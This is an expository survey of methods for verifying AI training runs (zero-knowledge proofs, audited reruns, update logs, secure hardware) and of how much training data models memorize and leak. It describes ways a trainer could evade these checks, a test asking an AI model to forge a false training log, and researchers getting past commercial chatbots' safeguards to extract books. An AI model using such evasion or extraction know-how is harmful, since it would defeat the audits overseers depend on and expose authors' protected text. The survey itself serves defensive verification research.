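A verifier who reruns only a sample of training steps can miss a few false ones, and one who reruns them all has to see all the data. A zero-knowledge proof would in principle avoid both problems, because it can cover every step while revealing nothing about the data or the weights except that the trainer's claim about them is true. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof.

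### What a zero-knowledge proof of training establishes

The trainer publishes commitments to the starting weights, the data and the final weights. The proof then shows that the trainer knows weights and data matching those commitments, and that applying the declared training rule to the starting weights and data produces the final weights. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that an honest trainer can convince the verifier almost every time, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of doing so.

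To make a proof, the trainer has to turn each gradient step into equations that use only addition and multiplication. In the toy model, a step from w to w′ on example x gives the equation 2w′ = w + x. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the trainer also has to scale up any fractions. If we multiply everything by 8, the data 2, 4, 6 become 16, 32, 48, and the checkpoints 0, 1, 2.5, 4.25 become 0, 8, 20, 34. The three steps are now:

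- 2 × 8 = 0 + 16
- 2 × 20 = 8 + 32
- 2 × 34 = 20 + 48

The false history 6, 6, 4 also satisfies its own three equations. A zero-knowledge proof therefore shows only that a history is possible, so the trainer still has to commit to the data before training.

One step of a language model involves billions of multiplications, mostly in matrix products, and the verifier can't check them one by one. In the sumcheck protocol, the prover treats the numbers as the values of a polynomial at points where every variable is 0 or 1. In each round, the verifier picks a random value for one variable, which halves the number of terms in the claimed sum. After 30 rounds, a claim about a billion terms reduces to a claim about the polynomial's value at one random point, which the verifier can check against the prover's commitment. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier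 almost always catches a false claim.

Other functions, such as exponentials, need public lookup tables, and the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in one. Liao and colleagues split each input to the exponential into five digits, look up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiply the results.

Proving a training run takes more computation than the training itself because the prover must encode each intermediate number, commit to it and include it in the proof, whereas ordinary training uses the number and discards it. A training step also contains about three times as much computation to prove as running the model once, because it includes a backward pass to compute the gradient.

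### From small networks to fine-tuning

zkDL, a system from 2023, could prove an update to a network of 10 million weights in less than a second, according to Liu and Sharma. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, combined the proofs of successive steps so that the final proof stayed small. It was much slower. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put its proving time at about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier, while Srivastava and colleagues put it at 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. Even at 15 minutes, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years.

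In 2025, researchers turned to the easier problem of proving fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains two small matrices alongside each chosen layer. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, rank-8 matrices reduce the number of trainable values from about 16.8 million to 65,536.

Liao and colleagues proved single LoRA steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On one GPU, the proof took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model. Computing the commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds respectively. Verification took less than 4 seconds. Each step used only one training example, and at about 13 minutes per step for the slowest model, 1,000 steps would take about nine days. LoRA makes the update smaller, but the proof still has to cover the forward and backward passes through the frozen weights.

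Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 17 seconds per step for rank 8 and 31 seconds for rank 16, with texts of 2,048 tokens. They combined 10,000 step proofs into one certificate in under nine minutes, and a laptop could check the final proof in about 0.18 seconds. Their proof can also show that the trainer kept to limits on the mix of data, such as a maximum share of medical text. But the proof uses approximations, so it accepts any update within a set error of the exact one. Several spoofs of proof-of-learning exploited this kind of tolerance.

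### Proving what the GPU really computed

All these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. GPUs train with floating-point numbers and round after each operation, but the proofs use scaled whole numbers. The difference hardly matters for a single answer from a model, but small differences grow over a long training run, so the proof could be about a run that ends at different weights from the ones the developer released. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang regard this problem as fundamental to the usual approach.

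A proposal from June 2026 is to check the GPU's own floating-point results, using zero-knowledge proofs only for samples of them. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, the GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate numbers per layer at every step, and a device installed by the auditor would hash the traffic between machines. If the auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that the results matched the hashes and that randomly chosen operations were correct.

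Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the developer's training costs for a model the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs repeat their calculations exactly. An earlier estimate for proving all of the training was about 500,000 times the original computation. Much of the saving comes from sampling, so a few false operations could again go undetected. Nobody has built the system. Its designers list 13 open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token.

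### Proving a score instead of a history

The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for proof of training, but the system proves a finished model's test score rather than how the model was trained. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and the trainer commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then computes the score and proves that the committed weights produce it.

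Liang and colleagues timed the main operations in a full zkLLMPoT proof at 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The time doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer. In the toy model, the proof would show that the weight 4.25 has a loss of 0.03125 on the number 4. That loss is the same whether the model was trained on 2, 4 and then 6 or only on 8.5, so these times don't show whether anyone can prove a training history at scale.

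Cryptographic proof could still be useful as part of a larger check. Memorization tests need only a model's losses on chosen texts, and a trainer could prove those losses for a series of committed checkpoints without revealing the weights.

### Accepting a run unless someone disputes it

Optimistic verification avoids most of the cryptography by accepting the trainer's result unless an auditor challenges it. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the auditor repeats the whole run and must get exactly the same weights, even on a different type of GPU. Both sides compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all the numerical differences caused by hardware.

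The exceptions are values close to a rounding boundary. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computes 2.499 where the auditor's computes 2.501. The trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs "down", and the auditor rounds down as well. But if the two values are 2.999 and 3.001, both sides already get 3, and an auditor who copied the trainer's "up" would get 4. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" for any value that isn't near a boundary.

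With this log, training runs matched exactly on three types of GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 megabytes per step, so a million steps would fill about 20 terabytes, although the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step.

If the two sides end up with different weights, they need to find where their training runs diverged. Each side stores hashes of its checkpoints in a tree, where every higher entry is the hash of the two entries below it, so the hash at the top depends on every checkpoint. Starting from the top, they compare the entries below and follow the earliest branch that differs. With about a million checkpoints (2²⁰), they can find the first one on which they disagree in 20 comparisons. They agree on the checkpoint before it, so a judge needs to rerun only the step between the two. A trainer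 who refuses to reveal an entry fails the audit.

With logging and rounding, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues' method took 6 seconds for the VGG-11 step that took Kaizen 22 minutes. But the auditor sees the data and the weights, and at least one auditor has to be honest. The trainer can also influence the result slightly by choosing which way to round near a boundary, though Srivastava and colleagues think this influence is too weak to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice.

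The binary search settles a dispute with little computation, but somebody must first repeat the entire run to discover that there is one. *OVIG* reduces that work by having a committee rerun randomly chosen intervals, and the trainer loses a deposit if a check fails. The recomputed weights don't have to match the recorded ones exactly. The committee computes gradients at both sets of weights and accepts the interval if the gradients differ no more than those from honest runs on ten types of GPU did. When a simulated attacker pushed the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B towards chosen wrong answers, the attack never succeeded within this limit. With intervals of 2,000 steps, it always succeeded against proof-of-learning's check, which measures the distance between weights.

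In *OVIG*'s modelled run of a million steps, which trained 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, checking 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computation. The committee would rerun 25 of 500 intervals, so a trainer who tampered with just one would have a 95% chance of avoiding a check. The trainer's deposit must be large enough to deter cheating despite those odds. If cheating gains a trainer $100, the chance of detection is 5% and honest trainers fail 0.5% of audits, the payment and deposit together must exceed $100 ÷ (0.05 − 0.005), or about $2,200. That may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but not someone to whom a hidden backdoor is worth far more than the deposit. *OVIG* also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it leaves out attacks on the optimizer's internal state.

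### Keeping evidence of every update

Liu and Sharma's log, from September 2026, avoids the need for an outside party to repeat the training. A recording program runs alongside the training and does the following at each update:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state, and hashes the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
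3. It computes a random-looking number from these records and a secret. In about 1% of cases, the number triggers a rerun of the update with the declared training code.
4. It signs the records with a key that it uses only once, and links them to the previous entry with a hash.

The trainer can't know whether the program will rerun an update until that update's result is on record. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so the trainer can't keep restarting until the checks miss the cheating.

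Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the much smaller result, called a projection. Suppose a row has four weights and the projection records only their sum. Changing one weight changes the sum, so a cheater has to alter at least two weights to keep the sum the same. If the projection records l random combinations of a row, a cheater has to alter at least l + 1 of its weights to hide a change.

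The 5% chance that 300 false updates all escape applies only to changes that show up in the projections or the optimizer's state, because a rerun compares those and only one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a trainer alters 1% of the weights without changing the projections or the optimizer's state. A rerun then has a 1% chance of catching the change, and only 1% of updates get a rerun, so the chance of catching each altered update is 1 in 10,000.

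Liu and Sharma therefore tested whether hidden changes could do any harm. On a model with 100 million parameters, they searched for changes that would alter its output on chosen texts without affecting the projection. The projection still revealed every altered model they report. This is good evidence that their search method fails, but their proof doesn't rule out a better one.

### Asking what was and was not used

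The log also contains a short hash of every sequence of a fixed number of consecutive tokens in each batch. To check whether the trainer used a passage, a verifier hashes it the same way and searches the log. A match shows that the passage was in the data. If the log is complete, finding no match shows that the exact sequence was not in the data.

The negative answer covers only exact sequences, so it doesn't rule out a paraphrase or a copy with a word changed in every stretch of text. Liu and Sharma also say that the trainer must publish the data and the training procedure for the log to protect against a false claim that a sample was left out. If the trainer publishes only the weights, the log still protects against the use of undeclared data.

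A trainer could also try to hide data in the training code, since code with a dataset written into it would need no other input. The log therefore includes a hash of the compiled code for one update, and the protocol limits that code's size. The verifier has to examine the starting weights separately, because the log doesn't cover how they were produced.

Of the methods with working software, this one comes closest to checking a whole pretraining run with acceptable overhead, since it adds less than a fifth to training time.

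### Whether the recording program can be forged

The recording program's signing key is in its code, and only obfuscation hides it from the trainer, who controls the machine. A trainer who extracted the key could sign a log of a run that never happened, including passing results for its checks. The program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their safeguards against interference there as "best-effort".

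The researchers call it an engineering assumption that nobody can forge the program's behaviour, and they didn't commission a professional security audit. They tested this by giving the AI model Kimi K3 the software and asking it to produce a valid but false log. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence, because a developer with something to hide could assign experts to the task for months.

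The security proof avoids the assumption by replacing the obfuscated program with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. But Liu and Sharma measured the low overhead with the obfuscated program, so they have yet to show the cryptographic guarantee and the low overhead in the same system.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware offers another way to protect a recording program from the computer's owner. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor designed to stop the owner from reading or changing its contents. The chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement identifying the program that ran there, called an attestation. If the program also hashes the training data and the resulting weights, one signature can link the program, the data and the weights.

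The statement is only as reliable as the key. Srivastava and colleagues warn that users lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. *OVIG* cites research showing that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internal workings or the host computer. Training is hard to protect this way because the suspect usually owns the machines and can take as long as they like to attack them.

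The verifier also has to trust the chip manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for international agreements, because only a few companies make the chips. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. An open design would reduce dependence on one company, but states would first have to agree on it.

Akgül and colleagues found that secure hardware added just 3–6% to training time, but the protected area contained only the program that selected the data and managed the run. A zero-knowledge proof covered the gradients, which stayed outside.

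### Trust, cost and scale

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What it shows | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen) | Cryptography | Every step follows the declared rule | 15–22 minutes per step | About 10 million parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA (zkLoRA) | Cryptography | A fine-tuning step is correct | 5–13 minutes per one-example step | 13 billion |
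| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (zkLLMPoT) | Cryptography | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 131 seconds at the largest size | 13 billion |
| Full rerun with a rounding log | At least one honest auditor | The whole run repeats exactly | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus the auditor's rerun | 117 million |
| Random audits with a deposit (*OVIG*) | An honest committee majority and a trainer who wants to avoid losses | Sampled intervals are close to honest training | 14.3% more computation | 4 billion, with 24.9 million trained in the cost estimate |
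| Log of every update (Training Witnesses) | A recording program that the trainer can't forge | Which data the run used, with sampled reruns | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion |
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer and the secrecy of the chips' keys | Which program ran | 3–6% more time for a control program | – |

Model size alone is a poor guide to what is practical. zkLoRA's result covers one small update to a mostly frozen model with 13 billion parameters, whereas Liu and Sharma's program in Training Witnesses keeps up with ordinary training of all the weights in a model with 2 billion. Even so, the largest version of Llama 3.1 has about 200 times as many parameters as that smaller model.

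The best method depends on who is checking. A company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model can usually show its data to an auditor and demand a deposit, so reruns are already practical. Verification is harder between rival states, since neither is likely to hand over its data or trust a program or chip that the other may have tampered with. They could wait for zero-knowledge proofs to become affordable for whole runs or, as Shavit proposed, rerun parts of the training on a closed cluster that both sides trust.

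## How much information about the data weights can hold

Unlike a training log, which can be as long as the trainer likes, the final weights have a fixed size. This limits how much of the training history an investigator could recover from them by any method, and information theory gives the limit in bits.

### Information about the data and about its source

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty: picking one of 2^k equally likely possibilities takes k bits. The mutual information between the data X and the weights W is the difference between two entropies:

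I(X; W) = H(X) − H(X | W)

H(X) is a person's uncertainty about the data before they see the weights, and H(X | W) is their uncertainty afterward. In the toy model, someone who already knows that the trainer used 2, 4 and 6 can work out their order from the final weight. There are six possible orders, so for that person the mutual information is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

Some of this information concerns the source of the data, not the particular dataset. A model's grasp of English grammar shows that its data were in English, but any other large sample of English would have taught it the same grammar. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, separate the two by imagining an observer who already has a complete description of the source, P. I(X; W | P) is how much this observer would still learn about the dataset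 X from the weights W. The observer would learn nothing from the model's grammar, but would learn something from its ability to complete a stranger's phone number.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, call the two parts generalization and unintended memorization. They measure compression instead of entropy, because entropy describes random draws and an investigator has only one dataset and one model. A language model that assigns a text the probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits. A reference model, usually larger and trained on much more text, stands in for the source. If the reference model compresses a text to 200 bits and the trained model compresses it to 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the reference model compresses the text at least as well as the trained model, the measured memorization is zero. Comparing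 the two models avoids mistaking ability for memory, since a model that correctly gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it.

### Measuring capacity with random text

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on text with no patterns to learn. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. Knowing one sequence doesn't help predict another, so a model can compress a sequence below 704 bits only by memorizing part of it.

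GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters were trained on increasingly large random datasets, for a million steps each. They memorized small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size, the amount memorized stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and models trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83. Doubling the file size added only about a third of a bit per parameter, so most of the bits in a weight store nothing about the data that this test can detect.

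Capacity could be higher than 3.6 bits per parameter, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most information. The only certain upper limit is the size of the file, which is 16 or 32 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. Memorization rose with the amount of data until the dataset held more information than the model could store, after which the models memorized less of their particular texts. Their predictions on unseen text got worse just before that point and improved after it, a pattern known as double descent. One explanation is that a model without room to store each text separately has to use the same weights for what many texts have in common.

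### Why the figure varies

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Their tiny models had roughly 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Each example was four random tokens followed by a random label, and only the label counted toward the total. With 115 possible labels, an example could add at most 6.8 bits, whereas Morris and colleagues scored all 64 tokens in a sequence.

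The training settings also made memorization harder. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, stopped after at most 5,000 passes over the data, and applied dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step. They describe the result as the most storage their models achieved, not an upper limit for the architecture.

Other experiments suggest that the figure depends on the task and on which weights the trainer updates. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) closely followed Morris and colleagues' method and got almost the same result when they fine-tuned every weight of a small model. The small matrices that LoRA adds, called adapters, stored less per trained parameter. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those on the feed-forward layers stored 50% more than those on the attention layers.

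In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) trained small models to recognize which random strings were on a list. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used strings of 100 random zeros and ones. They counted a string as fully memorized if the model predicted at least 90% of it correctly, and ignored any string below that threshold.

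| Experiment | What the model had to learn | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Every token of random sequences | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of random sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA | Every token of random sequences | 2.0–3.4 |
| Guo and Li | Which random strings were on a list | About 2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of 100 bits | 0.5–1 |
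| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 0.8 |

The range is wider than the 2 to 4 bits that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives in its summary of earlier work. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about eight, which is small compared with the gap between a large model's capacity and the size of its training data.

Models also store more per parameter when facts are repeated more often in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A large model sees most of its training text far less often than that, so it probably stores less about its data than these tests suggest. However, in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, models that had already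 memorized many random strings needed fewer repetitions to memorize new ones, and the largest one-layer model learned some strings after seeing them once.

Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier experiments understate capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned the settings too little. They trained one-layer networks on random lists of facts, repeating each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest network that could recall the whole list. The number of facts a network could recall grew exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which has a row for every entity and so grows with the list. The model as a whole is still subject to the file-size limit, since each independent random fact takes up a fixed number of bits and so does each weight.

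### From bits per parameter to bits per token

Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. Even if the training text were compressed to one bit per token, it would take up about 520 times that capacity. The weights certainly can't hold more than 16 bits per parameter, and even at that limit the compressed text would be more than 100 times too large. Nobody can therefore recover the whole corpus from these weights, whichever of the measured figures is right. The rule that full reconstruction needs more parameters than the data have values reflects the same limit.

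The average is a poor guide to how much of any particular text a model stores, though, because a model doesn't spread its storage evenly. At a generous 10 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes a million bits, or about 0.003% of the model's capacity. If the model stored nothing else, it would have room for nearly 29,000 such books. But it also needs room for grammar, facts and everything else it can do.

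Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model on 10,000 texts of 64 tokens each. At 10 bits per token, the set contains 6.4 million bits, and the model could hold about 4,500 times that much. A LoRA adapter can hold less. If it has 65,536 trainable values per layer, as in the earlier rank-8 example, and each value stores 2.0 to 3.4 bits, the developer would have to adapt 29 to 49 layers for the adapter to hold the whole set.

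Whether fine-tuning uses this capacity depends on the method. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter once on correct answers and once with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own attempts. When both versions were equally good at adding three-digit numbers, the one trained on correct answers held about three times as much information about its particular examples. They had also planted two-digit secrets in some of the answers. Training on the answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever produced a secret by chance and so was never rewarded for one. The weights are therefore likely to reveal less about reinforcement learning than about training on correct answers, and reinforcement learning is also the stage that transcript protocols have most trouble covering.

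Later training can also erase earlier data. When Nguyen and colleagues switched a one-layer model to a new set of random strings halfway through training, it learned the new set and forgot the old one. They recovered part of the old set by restoring the feed-forward weights from a checkpoint saved before the switch. An investigator with only the final weights couldn't do this, which is one reason intermediate checkpoints are valuable evidence.

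### What an accurate model has to store

Brown and colleagues proved that for some tasks, any model with close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the information in its training set, including details irrelevant to the task. The proof covers every training method and type of model.

One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting text. The data come from many groups, each with its own hidden string of d random bits. Each training example gives a group's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with a few bits flipped. The model then sees a new fragment from some group and has to predict the next bit. If there are as many examples as groups, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their group.

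For the proof, imagine that Alice has the only example from a group and sends Bob a message, which represents the model. Bob receives a new fragment of the same string and has to name the next bit. Alice doesn't know where Bob's fragment will end, so her message has to cover nearly every bit she has. If there are no flipped bits and Bob's error rate is within ε of the best possible, the message must contain at least

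(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

Here (d + 1)/2 is the average length of Alice's example and h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. If d is 1,000 and ε is 1%, the message must contain at least 430 of about 500 bits.

So far, everything in the message is useful knowledge about the hidden string. But when some bits are flipped, Alice can't tell which ones because she has only one copy, so her message has to include the mistakes too. An observer who knew all the hidden strings would still learn from the model where the mistakes were, and I(X; W | P) measures this information.

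In the other task, the examples in each group share a few fixed features, and the rest of their features are random. A single example doesn't show which features are fixed, so the model has to store most of that example's features. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data of this kind and attacked them using only queries. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97% of the bits of the examples that were alone in their group. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the stored bits efficiently.

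The proof assumes that the groups are independent and that the trainer doesn't know their hidden strings or features in advance. It also depends on many groups having only one example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows how quickly the need to memorize falls as the number of examples grows.

They considered a model that must distinguish members of one cluster from background data after seeing n examples of the cluster. In one version, each example is a very noisy copy of a hidden centre with d coordinates. Each coordinate is of little use alone, but together they are enough to classify new points, even after one example. Any reasonably accurate model must then store at least about d/n bits about its particular examples. For clusters with a few fixed features, as in Brown and colleagues' task, the requirement is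 about d/4ⁿ bits. It falls faster as n grows because each extra example rules out about half of the features that had matched only by chance.

The proof relies on the fact that a new test point is related to the training set only through the hidden centre, so the two share little information. By a strong data processing inequality, anything computed from the training set, including a model, contains at most ρ times as much information about the test point as about the training set. To classify the test point, the model must contain at least c bits about it, and therefore at least c/ρ bits about the training set. Most of these bits remain after subtracting the information about the centre itself. For the noisy copies, ρ is roughly n/d, which gives the requirement of d/n bits. With more examples, the training set contains more information about the centre, and so about the test point, which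 reduces how much the model has to store.

The bound is close to the best possible when n is below about √d. A trainer can average the examples, keep only about d/n coordinates (slightly more, to allow for rounding), and still get an accurate classifier.

These results suggest that unusual material should leave the most individual detail in the weights, since the model can't learn it from similar examples. Forged transcripts also fail most often on unusual examples. But the tasks behind these results are much simpler than language, and *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that whether memorization is unavoidable depends on how one defines it and on what kind of model the trainer produces. An 8-billion-parameter model also couldn't store a constant share of 15 trillion tokens, even if the best possible accuracy required it, so it would be less accurate on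 rare material than a larger model could be.

### Recovering a corpus and answering one question

Most people who want to know about a model's history have a narrower question than what the entire training set was. The answer to a narrow question takes up very little space:

| Question | Bits in the answer |
|---|---|
| Was this text in the training data? | 1 |
| Which of two million published models is the parent? | 21 |
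| In what order did training use a million documents? | 18.5 million |
| What was the entire corpus, at one bit per token? | 15 trillion |

The model in the example can hold every answer except the last. Checking a claim takes less information than finding the answer. If Alice already has the order of her million documents, she needs only about 10 bits of evidence from Bob's model, rather than 18.5 million, to reach a p-value of 1/1,000, because specifying one possibility in 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 bits.

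Nobody knows during training which text an investigator will later ask about, so the weights would have to contain an answer for every text. Guo and Li calculated that if a test never misses a text that was in the training data, the model must store at least log₂(1/f) bits per training text, where f is the false positive rate. A rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits per text, and a rate of one in a million requires 20. At a false positive rate of 1%, even a test that misses half of the training texts needs 2.3 bits per text. The proof assumes that the training texts are chosen at random from a vastly larger set of possible texts.

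If the 15 trillion tokens are divided into documents of 1,000 tokens each, there are 15 billion documents, and at the measured capacity the model can hold about 1.9 bits for each. That is too little for even the test that misses half of the documents, if the test has to work equally well for all of them. This fits Morris and colleagues' prediction that the standard membership test does no better than chance on an average text from such a corpus. Documents that take up far more than 1.9 bits, perhaps because they are unusual or appear many times, are better candidates for a test.

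Identifying a model's parent takes less information, because the answer is only 21 bits per model, however large the training set was. A fine-tuned model usually contains far more evidence than that in the weights it inherits. But a distilled student may inherit no weights, and training may not have stored those 21 bits even though the student has room for them.

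## What training text can be recovered from a language model

A large model can store thousands of books but not its whole training corpus. The most direct way to learn which texts it stored is extraction, or getting the model to output them. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models can reproduce training text word for word, and researchers have since measured how much of particular books can be extracted from a model.

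### How much of a book a model has memorized

The widest survey so far comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used as training data. For each passage of 100 tokens, they gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

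p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

With open weights, one pass through the passage gives all 50 probabilities without generating any text. If a model gives every token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the test every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its text that lies in at least one extractable continuation.

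Coverage varied widely between books and between models. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, for three models whose developers trained on Books3.

| Model | Harry Potter, p ≥ 1% | Harry Potter, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

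Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorized most. That model could continue only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, so the average is a poor guide to any one book. Popular books tended to have the highest coverage, perhaps because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. Model size also matters, but models of about the same size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 4% and 6%.

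The result also depends on how much of the book the investigator supplies. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when Llama 3.1 70B was given 800 tokens before each continuation instead of 50.

To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books that came out after the Llama models were trained. They could extract only copyright notices and well-known quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and again extracted only famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible. An extractable passage is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on those words, but the words may have come from a source other than the book.

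### Recognizing a text and getting it back

This test requires the text of the book. Recovering *Beloved* this way would require already having half of it to get the rest. At a p of 0.1%, the model would produce the right continuation about once in a thousand attempts, with nothing to show which one was right.

One exception is Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced an entire 304-page Harry Potter book almost exactly, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues gave the model the first few characters of the opening sentence and used beam search, which follows several of the most likely continuations at once and keeps the best. The only other help they gave was a numbered heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter.

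Most memorized text is far easier to recognize than to recover. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the difference by pairing each book with a later one by the same author, published after the model's training. They removed old quotations from the later book, took its highest-scoring passage as the limit of what a model can predict without having seen the text, and counted anything above that limit as memorized. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would generate only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the rest had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, and producing such a passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Repeated sampling can't recover these passages in practice, so an investigator needs a copy of the book to detect that the model memorized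 them.

Counting only exact matches misses some text that a reader would call a copy. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), an early Llama model had a 14% chance of continuing a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 36% chance of continuing it with at most a few tokens changed. Allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data.

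Short matches can overstate memorization. When Cooper and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 32B for the next 10 tokens of Wikipedia articles it had trained on, it reproduced them exactly 7.5% of the time. The rate was 1.8% for articles written after its training, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

### Books from commercial models

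Commercial services usually hide the token probabilities and try to stop their models from reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered long stretches of books from four services in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two complied, and the other two did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The researchers counted text as recovered only if it appeared in near-exact stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order.

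The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most other attempts on the 13 books recovered 10% or less, though even 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, and no model could continue its opening.

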